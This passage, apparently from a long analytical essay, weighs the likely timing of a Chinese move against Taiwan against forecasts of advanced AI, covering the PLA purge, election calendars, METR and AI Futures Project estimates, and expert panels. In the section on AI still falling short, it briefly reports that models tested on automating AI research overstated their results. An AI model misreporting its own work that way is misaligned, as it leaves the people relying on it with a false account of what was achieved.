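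China's routine military activity around Taiwan would give the island less warning that a particular exercise was the start of a real operation. China held seven large exercises there between August 2022 and December 2025, which moved from closing off areas of sea and air to rehearsing a blockade and, most recently, the seizure of territory. Chinese military aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone 3,764 times in 2025, 22 per cent more than the year before. The dispute over invasion readiness is therefore a poor guide to when a quarantine might come, since Beijing could start one as soon as next month.

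### Could an invasion succeed?

The most prominent sceptic is Dennis Blair, who commanded US forces in the Pacific and was later Director of National Intelligence. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2026 that China cannot conquer Taiwan and that trends in military technology now favour the island and the United States. Semafor's *China's limited defense capacity* summarises his argument that China's maritime power is merely comparable to that of France, Japan or Britain, and that army generals with a "breathtaking ignorance" of war at sea dominate the PLA. According to Domino Theory, Blair also wrote that China consistently fails in Pentagon war games that include both sides' most secret weapons.

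In an August reply, Shugart counted more than twice as many combat vessels in China's navy as in the French, Japanese and British navies combined. That comparison leaves out China's coast guard, maritime militia, land-based missiles and merchant ships. Shugart also doubts that drones will save Taiwan. Taiwan's president has proposed building about 200,000 over five years, roughly as many as Ukraine plans to build every ten days in 2026. American success against Iran is also a poor guide to a war with China, because Iran's missiles and targeting intelligence are far inferior to China's.

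Blair's war games could be the best evidence on either side, but nobody without clearance can check their assumptions. The crucial one is presumably that America fights, and neither Blair nor Xi can know whether an American president would decide to. In most of the public games, Taiwan, the United States and Japan together repel a landing, so those games are little help in judging how Taiwan would do alone.

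"Cannot" therefore seems too strong. Shugart's weaker claim, that China has or will soon have a plausible path to success, is easier to defend. But the reply mostly lists what China owns and does not show that the PLA could coordinate all of it under fire. Such coordination depends partly on the PLA's commanders, and Xi has removed many of them.

### The purge

On 24 January 2026 China announced investigations of General Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and General Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Their removal left Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who rose through the military's anti-corruption apparatus, as the only members of a commission that had seven in 2022.

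The Party expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu in September. *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) counts 33 party expulsions on 29 October alone. *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Central Committee promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo that day, but that he and Xi remained the only members of the Central Military Commission. James Char, a Singapore-based scholar of the Chinese military, does not expect Xi to fill the five vacant seats before the Party Congress in late 2027.

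One reading is that the purge has reduced the PLA's readiness. Zhang Youxia, who fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam, was its most senior officer with combat experience. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute finds it hard to imagine that upheaval on this scale would not hamper a full-scale operation against Taiwan. Xi has promoted new generals to key commands, but CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts. The turnover also probably delayed both of China's major exercises around Taiwan in 2025, according to Lawfare. Lower-level units seem to have escaped most of the disruption, so the routine pressure on Taiwan continues.

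ICDS raises a more alarming possibility, that Xi removed Zhang Youxia because the general thought an early attack infeasible and preferred 2035 to 2027 as the deadline. If so, the purge removed a restraint on Xi. Hõbepappel takes the claim about 2035 from another analyst, K. Tristan Tang, and concedes that the real reason for the purge is "anybody's guess". The official explanation is corruption and disloyalty. Saxena draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that a leader confident of victory would hardly gut the high command a year before attempting it.

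The evidence that the purge reduced readiness is stronger than the evidence for any particular motive behind it. Whatever the motive, Xi has removed experienced officers who might have contradicted an optimistic plan, and their replacements have seen what happened to them. Lawfare argues that a military that cannot tell its leader hard truths is the most likely to promise a short war. The disruption should fade as new commanders settle in, but the shortage of candid advice could last as long as Xi rules. The purge therefore probably makes an invasion less likely in 2027 but could make a badly judged one more likely afterwards.

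### Reasons to act soon

Xi is 73, and a fourth term as Party leader would end in 2032, when he would be 79. He has said that the Taiwan question should not pass to the next generation. If he wants unification as his personal legacy, he has perhaps two more terms to achieve it. Concern for his legacy can also restrain him, because a failed invasion could end his rule and perhaps the Party's. Saxena thinks Xi can accept never taking Taiwan but can't risk being the leader who lost it.

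Gregory Moore makes the most systematic argument for urgency in *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard*, an article from early in Trump's second term. He lists 13 conditions that Xi might watch and asks whether waiting helps or hurts China on each. He finds that only two favour waiting: the PLA needs more time to prepare, and China's economy is weak. The other 11 favour acting soon. They include the growth of a separate Taiwanese identity, China's ageing population, America's deepening support for Taiwan and China's current lead in hypersonic missiles. Moore therefore thinks an invasion is likely within one to three years.

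The count of 11 to two is misleading because some of the 11 overlap. Two concern semiconductors, two concern hypersonic weapons and four concern America's commitment or hostility, so there are closer to six separate considerations. PLA readiness could also outweigh all of them, since an army that expects to lose would gain nothing by attacking before the window closes.

Several of the individual items are weak reasons for haste:

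- Demographic decline is slow. Moore concedes that it may not weigh heavily for the next few years and would matter more after seven, ten or twenty.
- Taiwanese identity has nearly stopped moving. Moore reports that 61 per cent of people in Taiwan saw themselves as exclusively Taiwanese in 2022, and the figure for late 2025 that ICDS gives is 62 per cent.
- American support has become less certain. Trump has held up an arms package worth about $14 billion since visiting Beijing in May 2026 and calls it a "negotiating chip".

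Moore counts economic decline as a reason for caution, because a struggling economy is less able to absorb the cost of a war, but adds that Xi might risk one over Taiwan to revive the economy or rally the public.

China would have a motive for a preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be relatively weaker later, if its present military advantage were temporary. Shugart's evidence suggests that the advantage isn't temporary. China has roughly 600 hypersonic weapons deployed, while the United States is only beginning to field its own, and China is adding more than 800 offensive missiles a year. If China's position is still improving, it loses little by waiting. If Beijing shared Blair's optimism about American and Taiwanese technology, it would have more reason to hurry or to give up on invasion altogether.

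China could also gain an advantage from American distraction. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Beijing might see indifference in Washington as a chance to invade in 2026 (reported in Taipei Times, 2026). The war with Iran has since used up American munitions. Admiral Paparo denies that this has weakened deterrence, because the United States has kept most of its anti-ship weapons, which would matter most around Taiwan. But he wants more strike missiles and Patriot interceptors, so his command's stocks are evidently not full.

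### Reasons to wait

A war with the United States would be ruinous even if China won. Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* forecasts tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths on each side, the possible loss of dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft, and a global economic cost that could reach tens of trillions of dollars. China's economy depends heavily on exports that such a war would interrupt.

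Failure is also a serious risk, and waiting reduces it as long as the PLA keeps improving. But the PLA has gone to war unprepared before. Hõbepappel cites Korea in 1950 and India in 1962, and argues that in both cases Mao saw an immediate threat and believed he had no choice. By that logic, a Taiwanese declaration of independence could lead to war at almost any time, even if China's landing craft weren't ready.

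Beijing also has some hope of getting what it wants through politics. The Kuomintang's leader, Cheng Li-wun, wants closer ties with the mainland and accepts that there is only one China. If Cheng or another Kuomintang candidate won the presidency in 2028, Xi might start to hope for peaceful unification and put off an attack. Largely for this reason, Hõbepappel expects no attack in 2027 or 2028, and perhaps none in 2029.

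A lot would have to go right for that forecast to come true. Cheng had not won the Kuomintang's nomination when Hõbepappel wrote in March, and President Lai's Democratic Progressive Party made gains in the November 2026 local elections, which suggests it is in better shape than it looked then. Even a Kuomintang president could not deliver unification, because most Taiwanese prefer the status quo and reject Beijing's terms. A Kuomintang victory would probably delay a war, but the effect could wear off once Beijing saw no progress toward unification.

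### The calendar

| Date | Event | Bearing on the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | PLA centenary | Target date for the modernisation goal |
| Autumn 2027, probably October | 21st Party Congress | Xi expected to win a fourth term and fill the military commission |
| January 2028 | Taiwan's presidential and legislative elections | Shows Beijing whether a friendlier government is possible |
| 20 May 2028 | Taiwan's new presidential term begins | A Lai second term would start here |
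| 7 November 2028 | US presidential election | May show how willing the next president is to fight |
| 20 January 2029 | Trump's term ends | End of the period in which, Trump says, Xi promised not to invade |

The months before the Congress look like a poor time for China to choose war. Xi faces no visible challenge, so he has little reason to risk his position just before the Congress, which is likely to confirm his power. An attack between the Congress and Taiwan's election would give up the chance of a friendlier government in Taipei just before Beijing learned whether voters had chosen one.

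After Taiwan's election in January 2028, China's reasons for delay depend more on who won. Newsroom America's *Breaking Defense Previews Reagan Forum as Taiwan Warns on China* (2026) reports a warning from Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, that China could "launch something major" after the 2028 elections, though the threat "might get delayed". That phrase, "something major", could mean a blockade as easily as an invasion.

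Xi's promise, as Trump describes it, would rule out an invasion until 2029. But the evidence for the promise is Trump's own account of a private conversation, and Xi could easily break his word. The promise also concerned an invasion, so it provides little reassurance about a quarantine.

### What American officials expect

Reuters reported on 1 October 2026 that US officials think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely (*US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline*, The Straits Times, 2026). Its anonymous sources were two current officials, one former official and one person familiar with the matter. Their main reasons were that the anti-corruption campaign has delayed military readiness and that Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's election. One official said that "way too many pieces" were not yet in place for what would be the hardest military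 operation since the Normandy landings.

The same people think 2028 could be more dangerous. If the Democratic Progressive Party wins a fourth consecutive term, and especially if voters re-elect Lai, Beijing may increasingly look to force. "I think 2028 becomes pretty sporty," one official said of that case. This forecast is conditional on the election result, so turning it into a probability also requires estimating the party's chance of winning.

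Three sources thought Beijing might also wait for the outcome of the American election, partly because American voters have grown warier of military action abroad. One official thought the election would matter less than it once did, because Beijing sees both US parties as largely aligned on Taiwan. If the three are right, the danger would start very late in 2028 or in 2029, about when AGI would arrive under the shorter forecasts.

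Two months later Paparo sounded more worried. The admiral warned of China's growing confidence and, according to Altman, told the Reagan National Defense Forum that China had added more than 30 naval combat vessels, 200 modern fighters and over 800 ballistic missiles in the previous 18 months. Its satellites had increased from 274 in 2021 to more than 1,200. Paparo thinks the United States can do very little to deter this build-up and should aim for enough superiority to deter an attack.

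These figures show what China is buying, but they are only indirect evidence of what Xi believes, and Paparo did not describe any intelligence about his beliefs. Xi's confidence could rise because the PLA has improved or because frightened officers tell him it has, and the purge makes the second more likely.

Most of what Paparo said is compatible with the Reuters account. China can be unready to invade in 2027 and still be growing more confident about 2029. Shugart's argument fits as well, since it is about whether China could win and gives no date for an attack.

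The sources conflict on one point, the size of China's recent exercises. An official told Reuters that the 2025 exercises were smaller and less threatening than those of recent years, that they "bounced back a bit" in 2026, and that Chinese officers seemed dissatisfied with their readiness. Paparo called the 2026 training the biggest ever and said the previous record was set in 2025. Paparo may have been counting the whole training season, including operations far out in the Philippine Sea, while the official counted only the drills aimed at Taiwan. If both meant the same exercises, one of them is wrong about a basic indicator of readiness.

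## How dates for advanced AI are forecast

Forecasters usually date advanced AI by extending a trend until it reaches the level they think a milestone requires. They have decent data on the trends, better than anyone has on Xi Jinping's intentions. But they have to guess the required level, so forecasters who start from the same data can reach dates that are years apart. The AI Futures Project publishes its inputs as well as its dates, so readers can see how it arrived at each date.

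### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) combines three methods of forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human programmers. The methods feed into one model, which tracks "effective compute", a measure that combines training compute with the software improvements that let developers get more out of it. Each method uses a different approach to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need.

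The oldest method uses the length of coding tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long the tasks an AI can complete would take a skilled person. An AI with a three-hour horizon at 80 per cent reliability succeeds at about four in five tasks that take people three hours. METR first estimated that these horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a later revision, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

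According to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses in April 2026 were that an Automated Coder would need 80 per cent reliability on tasks that take a person a year, and that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every four months. That month, AI could complete tasks of about three hours at that reliability. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the task length had to grow about 670-fold. That is 9.4 doublings, or a little over three years, which gives mid-2029. Kokotajlo's median date at the time was mid-2028, presumably because he expected the doublings to speed up.

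The weak point is the required length. Kokotajlo cut it from three years to one after seeing how good a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was. That change moves the date in the rough calculation above by about six months. According to the August update, nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

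The second method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies, and the forecasters now give it the most weight. This speedup is harder to measure than task length, but there is less doubt about how much of it an Automated Coder would require.

The third method uses revenue. The AI Futures Project fits a curve relating the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index is rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first reaches the milestone. They expect revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. Revenue also depends on things other than AI ability, such as profit margins and how much compute a company uses to serve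 customers.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. It is a weak reason, because the methods share most of one model and the same person chose the inputs for each. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have subconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Eli Lifland also looked at the results of the simple speed-up model before choosing speed-up values.

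### A worked example

The simple version of the speed-up method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates for them in August 2026 were a present speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20x for an Automated Coder.

A speed-up of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks the part above 1 and assumes that it grows exponentially:

wait = doubling time × log2((required speed-up − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

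With Kokotajlo's values, the quantity starts at 2 − 1 = 1 and has to reach 20 − 1 = 19. That takes log2(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The table shows the results of the same formula with other values.

| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Required speed-up | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
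| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 34 months | June 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.04x | 8 months | 20x | 71 months | July 2032 |

The required speed-up matters little. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the median value in the full model, adds four months to the wait. The doubling time matters more because the whole wait is proportional to it. The present speed-up matters a lot only if it is close to 1x, because AI would then have several more doublings to go.

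The evidence on the present speed-up is poor. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An April 2026 survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic gave an average estimate of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7x for all the labour in AI research and development. Kokotajlo's figure of 2x reflects his judgement about how to weigh these estimates.

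The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model behind the second figure was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo raised it to five months out of deference to colleagues. They argue that if staff always exaggerate by a similar amount, the growth rate should still be roughly right. But the two figures come from different surveys. The first is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. METR (2026) also judged that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed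 its questions.

The full model adds feedback, because AI that speeds up research brings the next improvement sooner. The forecasters then adjust its output by hand. These were their final dates for the Automated Coder in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
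| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts are within five months of each other on the earliest plausible dates and 40 years apart on the latest. Lifland added time for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of useful training data. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent. After the April update, a reader asked on the AI Futures Project's blog why Lifland and Kokotajlo disagreed. The reply was that, apart from the model's inputs, the biggest difference was probably in "vibes". Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents pointed to 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt that it would take longer.

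### How the dates have moved

When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later. A long tail of late dates can push the median past the most likely year. Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was already 2028. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

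| Forecast from | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder, slightly harder than the Automated Coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

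Both forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. The April revision was mainly due to faster growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, but also to the sudden usefulness of coding agents.

The November revision was much larger than it looks in the table, because the milestone is harder to reach. That milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected it during 2027. They also gave top-expert-dominating AI, their definition of AGI, a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. These forecasts replace the AGI medians from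 the spring, which were roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland.

The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company with access to internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted these estimates into a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of reaching that level by November had been less than 4 per cent.

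They then used several quick methods to turn the finding into a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027. They say they have not worked out why the old model was wrong, and they published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent.

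Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the overall rate of progress would be such a large change. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they have to improve at more than twice the old rate to double the total, perhaps two to three times. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If those matter equally, the labour speed-up has to be about the square of that number, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises the estimate to around 10x. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x.

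If 10x were also the right figure for programmers in November 2026, the simple model with a five-month doubling time would give a date of about April 2027 for the Automated Coder, a year earlier than its August result. The two kinds of speed-up differ, so that date is only a rough guide, but the change shows how much the August result depended on one uncertain input.

Outsiders cannot easily check the finding. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3x or 3x. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the report, adds that the figure falls to 1.4x when the calculation includes models from all developers. One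 possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on these reactions, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that timelines should get shorter but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and warns that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. That seems a sensible reading of one partly redacted report about one company. The move towards shorter timelines is well supported, but a group that changed its forecasts this much in three months could easily change them again.

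### The assumption of full speed

The AI Futures Project began to assume the fastest technically feasible progress only in August. Before that, its documents implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none, so the older and newer dates are not strictly comparable. The November forecasts similarly assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

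Even with a median of November 2027 on these terms, the Automated Coder has a less than even chance of existing by then if governments might restrict development, companies might agree to slow down, or a war might cut off the supply of chips. How much less depends on how likely those events are, which the forecasters chose not to estimate. They think a conditional forecast is more informative, which is reasonable for someone deciding whether to slow AI down. But anyone who wants to know whether war or AGI will come first has to account for these risks.

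The condition also makes the forecasts harder to score. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that happened and no Superhuman AI Researcher appeared in 2027, their forecast would not have been wrong, much as Admiral Davidson can say that a peaceful 2027 shows people listened. But the AI forecast involves visible intermediate steps, unlike the claim about deterrence. If development continues at full speed through 2027 and models do not take over more of the research, the forecast will have failed.

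### The expert panel

The most distant of the recent dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a panel surveyed in April and May. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). Panelists estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

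That is about 20 years after Lifland's date at the time for the Automated Coder. Some of the gap certainly comes from the definitions, since programming is one occupation and the panel's question covers nearly all office work. But Lifland's median for top-expert-dominating AI, which is also a broad milestone, was then about mid-2033, so moving from the narrow milestone to the broad one accounts for only about three of the 20 years for Lifland, and about one year for Kokotajlo.

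The two broad milestones don't match exactly either. The panel sets a lower standard, because a professional at the 90th percentile is not a top expert, but it requires AI to succeed in every such occupation, while the AI Futures Project requires virtually all cognitive tasks. A single profession that AI couldn't master could delay the panel's milestone for years. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a similar difference in wording moved the median forecast by 69 years, with the question about occupations producing a later date than the one about tasks. Nobody has asked the same panel about both milestones, so we can't tell how many of the remaining 17 years come from wording.

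Assuming that the milestone arrives this century makes the panel's dates earlier, because it removes the cases where AI takes longer. But panellists were free to allow for wars, regulation and shortages, which could make their dates later. The AI Futures Project now excludes these. The panellists also answered before METR's report and before AI solved a series of famous mathematical problems in the autumn.

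Forecasters probably still have a large, real disagreement after allowing for all this. The AI Futures Project expects AI that automates its own development to close the remaining gaps within a year or two. Someone who doubts this, or who expects each profession to need its own data and lengthy debugging, can accept the same trends in coding and still forecast a date in the 2040s.

### How past forecasts have done

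Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including the author's own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that developments that leaders expected within six months usually took between six and 18.

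| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR task length at 80% reliability | Most panellists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

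Todd was more bullish than most panellists on both of the tests in the table, so the typical forecast missed by even more.

The forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was around 2054. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

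Todd's early misses came mainly from assuming that progress might fall back to its pre-2024 pace, which it didn't. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, and attributes the acceleration to models that reason at length before answering.

*AI 2027* has done comparatively well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By August, with more data, the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 per cent. At 75 per cent, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months in reality. Kokotajlo uses this as a further check on the models, since progress at 75 per cent of the predicted pace would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in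 early 2028.

The components of the average vary widely. The blog Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and data-centre construction were raising the February figure, while the speed-up of AI research, which matters most for what happens next in the scenario, was only 17 per cent of what *AI 2027* had predicted. The objection was good at the time, but METR's report has since weakened it. Lifland and colleagues estimated in November that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Revenue is also ahead, as Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September, compared with the $38 billion that *AI 2027* predicted for the leading company.

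This record is a reason to distrust the panel's late dates, though it covers only 18 months and none of the scored predictions was about AGI. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. A forecaster could greatly underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still be about right on how long it takes AI to do a whole job.

### Evidence that AI still falls short

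Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI can automate AI research, the step on which the short timelines depend most. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models designed and ran their own experiments, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and the models overstated their results.

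The result is early, and the comparison was demanding. Owen and Bye used a single innovation, and researchers publish their successes, so most human teams with the same budget would probably have failed to match it too. But a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to match such innovations routinely.

The test result and METR's finding can both be right. Anthropic uses models more advanced than those it has released. Its researchers choose the questions and catch the mistakes, while AI does a growing share of the work in between. AI could double the pace of progress this way without being able to run a project alone. But the test does cast doubt on the assumption that the last parts of research will be as easy to automate as the first. If AI improves more slowly at choosing good ideas than at coding, human judgement will become the bottleneck and the acceleration will level off for a while.

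Office work also looks harder for AI than benchmark scores would suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees, including the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index. This is a more direct problem for forecasts of AGI than for forecasts of the Automated Coder, because a company could automate most of its programming with models that still can't be trusted to finish a report. AGI by 2028 would then require automated research to fix that within months.

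## How likely it is that war comes first

AI forecasters usually don't account for war when they predict the date of AGI. Baram Sosis objected to this in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 January 2026. Sosis argues that a war could start for reasons unrelated to AI and that its likely dates overlap with those for AGI.

### Sosis's argument

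The claim about causes has the best support. Sosis points to China's military build-up, its landing barges, propaganda that treats Taiwanese "provocations" as grounds for force, and open talk of "reeducation" after a takeover. None of this depends on Beijing caring about AI, and the Party adopted its 2027 goal years before AGI became a political issue. A later forum post, *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, describes another route, in which China takes advantage of a long American war with Iran, and the fighting in Ukraine, Iran and Taiwan merges into one world war. Two commenters on that post argued that if Taiwan formally declared independence, war would follow even if the PLA was not fully prepared.

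That January, traders on Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22 per cent by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. Sosis thought the 22 per cent was perhaps a bit high and had bet accordingly. For AI, Sosis used the AI Futures Project's model with Eli Lifland's inputs, which gave an Automated Coder in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034. On these numbers, the chance of an invasion before the Automated Coder arrived was more than one in three.

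The complaint about AI forecasts was also fair when Sosis made it. The AI Futures Project's overall forecasts did not mention a conflict. In another scenario that Sosis cites, China does not blockade Taiwan until 2034, and does so only because of US cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects. Sosis accepts that a model can reasonably omit such shocks, but wants forecasters to say when they omit them and to estimate how likely they are. The AI Futures Project has since disclosed the omission by stating that its dates assume the fastest technically feasible progress, but it still gives no probability of war.

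These premises support Sosis's conclusion that people should allow for a war when they forecast AI, but they don't show which event is more likely to come first. If the ranges of dates for the two events overlap, the chance that war comes first could be 10 per cent or 60 per cent, depending on how much of each range's probability falls in the early years.

### Kokotajlo's objection and the dates since

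Sosis originally wrote in the post that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* now expected AI to take off in the 2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this was a misleading reading of the project's new model and linked to a graph of the forecasters' actual timelines. Sosis apologised, explained that the dates came from Lifland's inputs, and changed the sentence to say that some of the forecasters' median dates for superintelligence were in the 2030s. Sosis conceded that even a median in the early 2030s leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date.

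A footnote now advises readers who are confident that superintelligence will be well on its way before 2030 to give the argument less weight. The AI Futures Project's forecasters largely fit that description today. In November 2026 they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. If they are right, a war would have to start within perhaps a year or two to come first, and US officials think an invasion is unlikely before 2028.

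The argument is stronger than it was for Sosis if one prefers the expert panel's medians of 2047 and 2050, because even a small annual chance of war adds up over 20 years. The move to earlier AI dates has weakened Sosis's case only for people who accept those dates.

Sosis argues in the post that war could start before leaders on either side take AGI seriously. If leaders recognise AGI before it arrives, war has less time to come first, so this claim is less likely to be true than the claim that war will precede AGI itself. The calculations below use the arrival of AGI because there are dated forecasts for it.

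### A trend and a decision

War analysts can extend trends too. They count China's missiles and landing ships and estimate when it will have enough for a war, much as AI forecasters estimate when models will be able to do a programmer's job. But a war also requires a decision, and analysts have no trend from which to predict it. China can already blockade Taiwan, according to the Pentagon, but has not done so. AGI, by contrast, will probably arrive soon after it becomes possible, because several companies are trying to build it as fast as they can.

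Timothy Heath (2022), a researcher at RAND, saw "a conspicuous lack of evidence" that Beijing had decided to use force. He thought that people had seriously overstated the significance of the evidence that had convinced many of them war was becoming more likely: intelligence about preparations for 2027, officials' statements about unification, and China's growing military advantage near Taiwan. In March 2026, the US intelligence agencies reached a similar view of 2027. This is only partly reassuring, because a decision by Xi and a few others might leave no public trace until shortly before an attack.

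The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) has written separate scenarios for a blockade in 2027, a full-scale invasion in 2032, and a campaign of missile and air strikes in 2037. The invasion comes during political uncertainty inside China, at a time when the United States has a clear technological advantage and will intervene. On military grounds, that is about the worst moment China could choose. The scenarios are not forecasts, and the IISS gives no probabilities for the years, but they are a useful reminder that China may not wait for the most favourable military balance before attacking.

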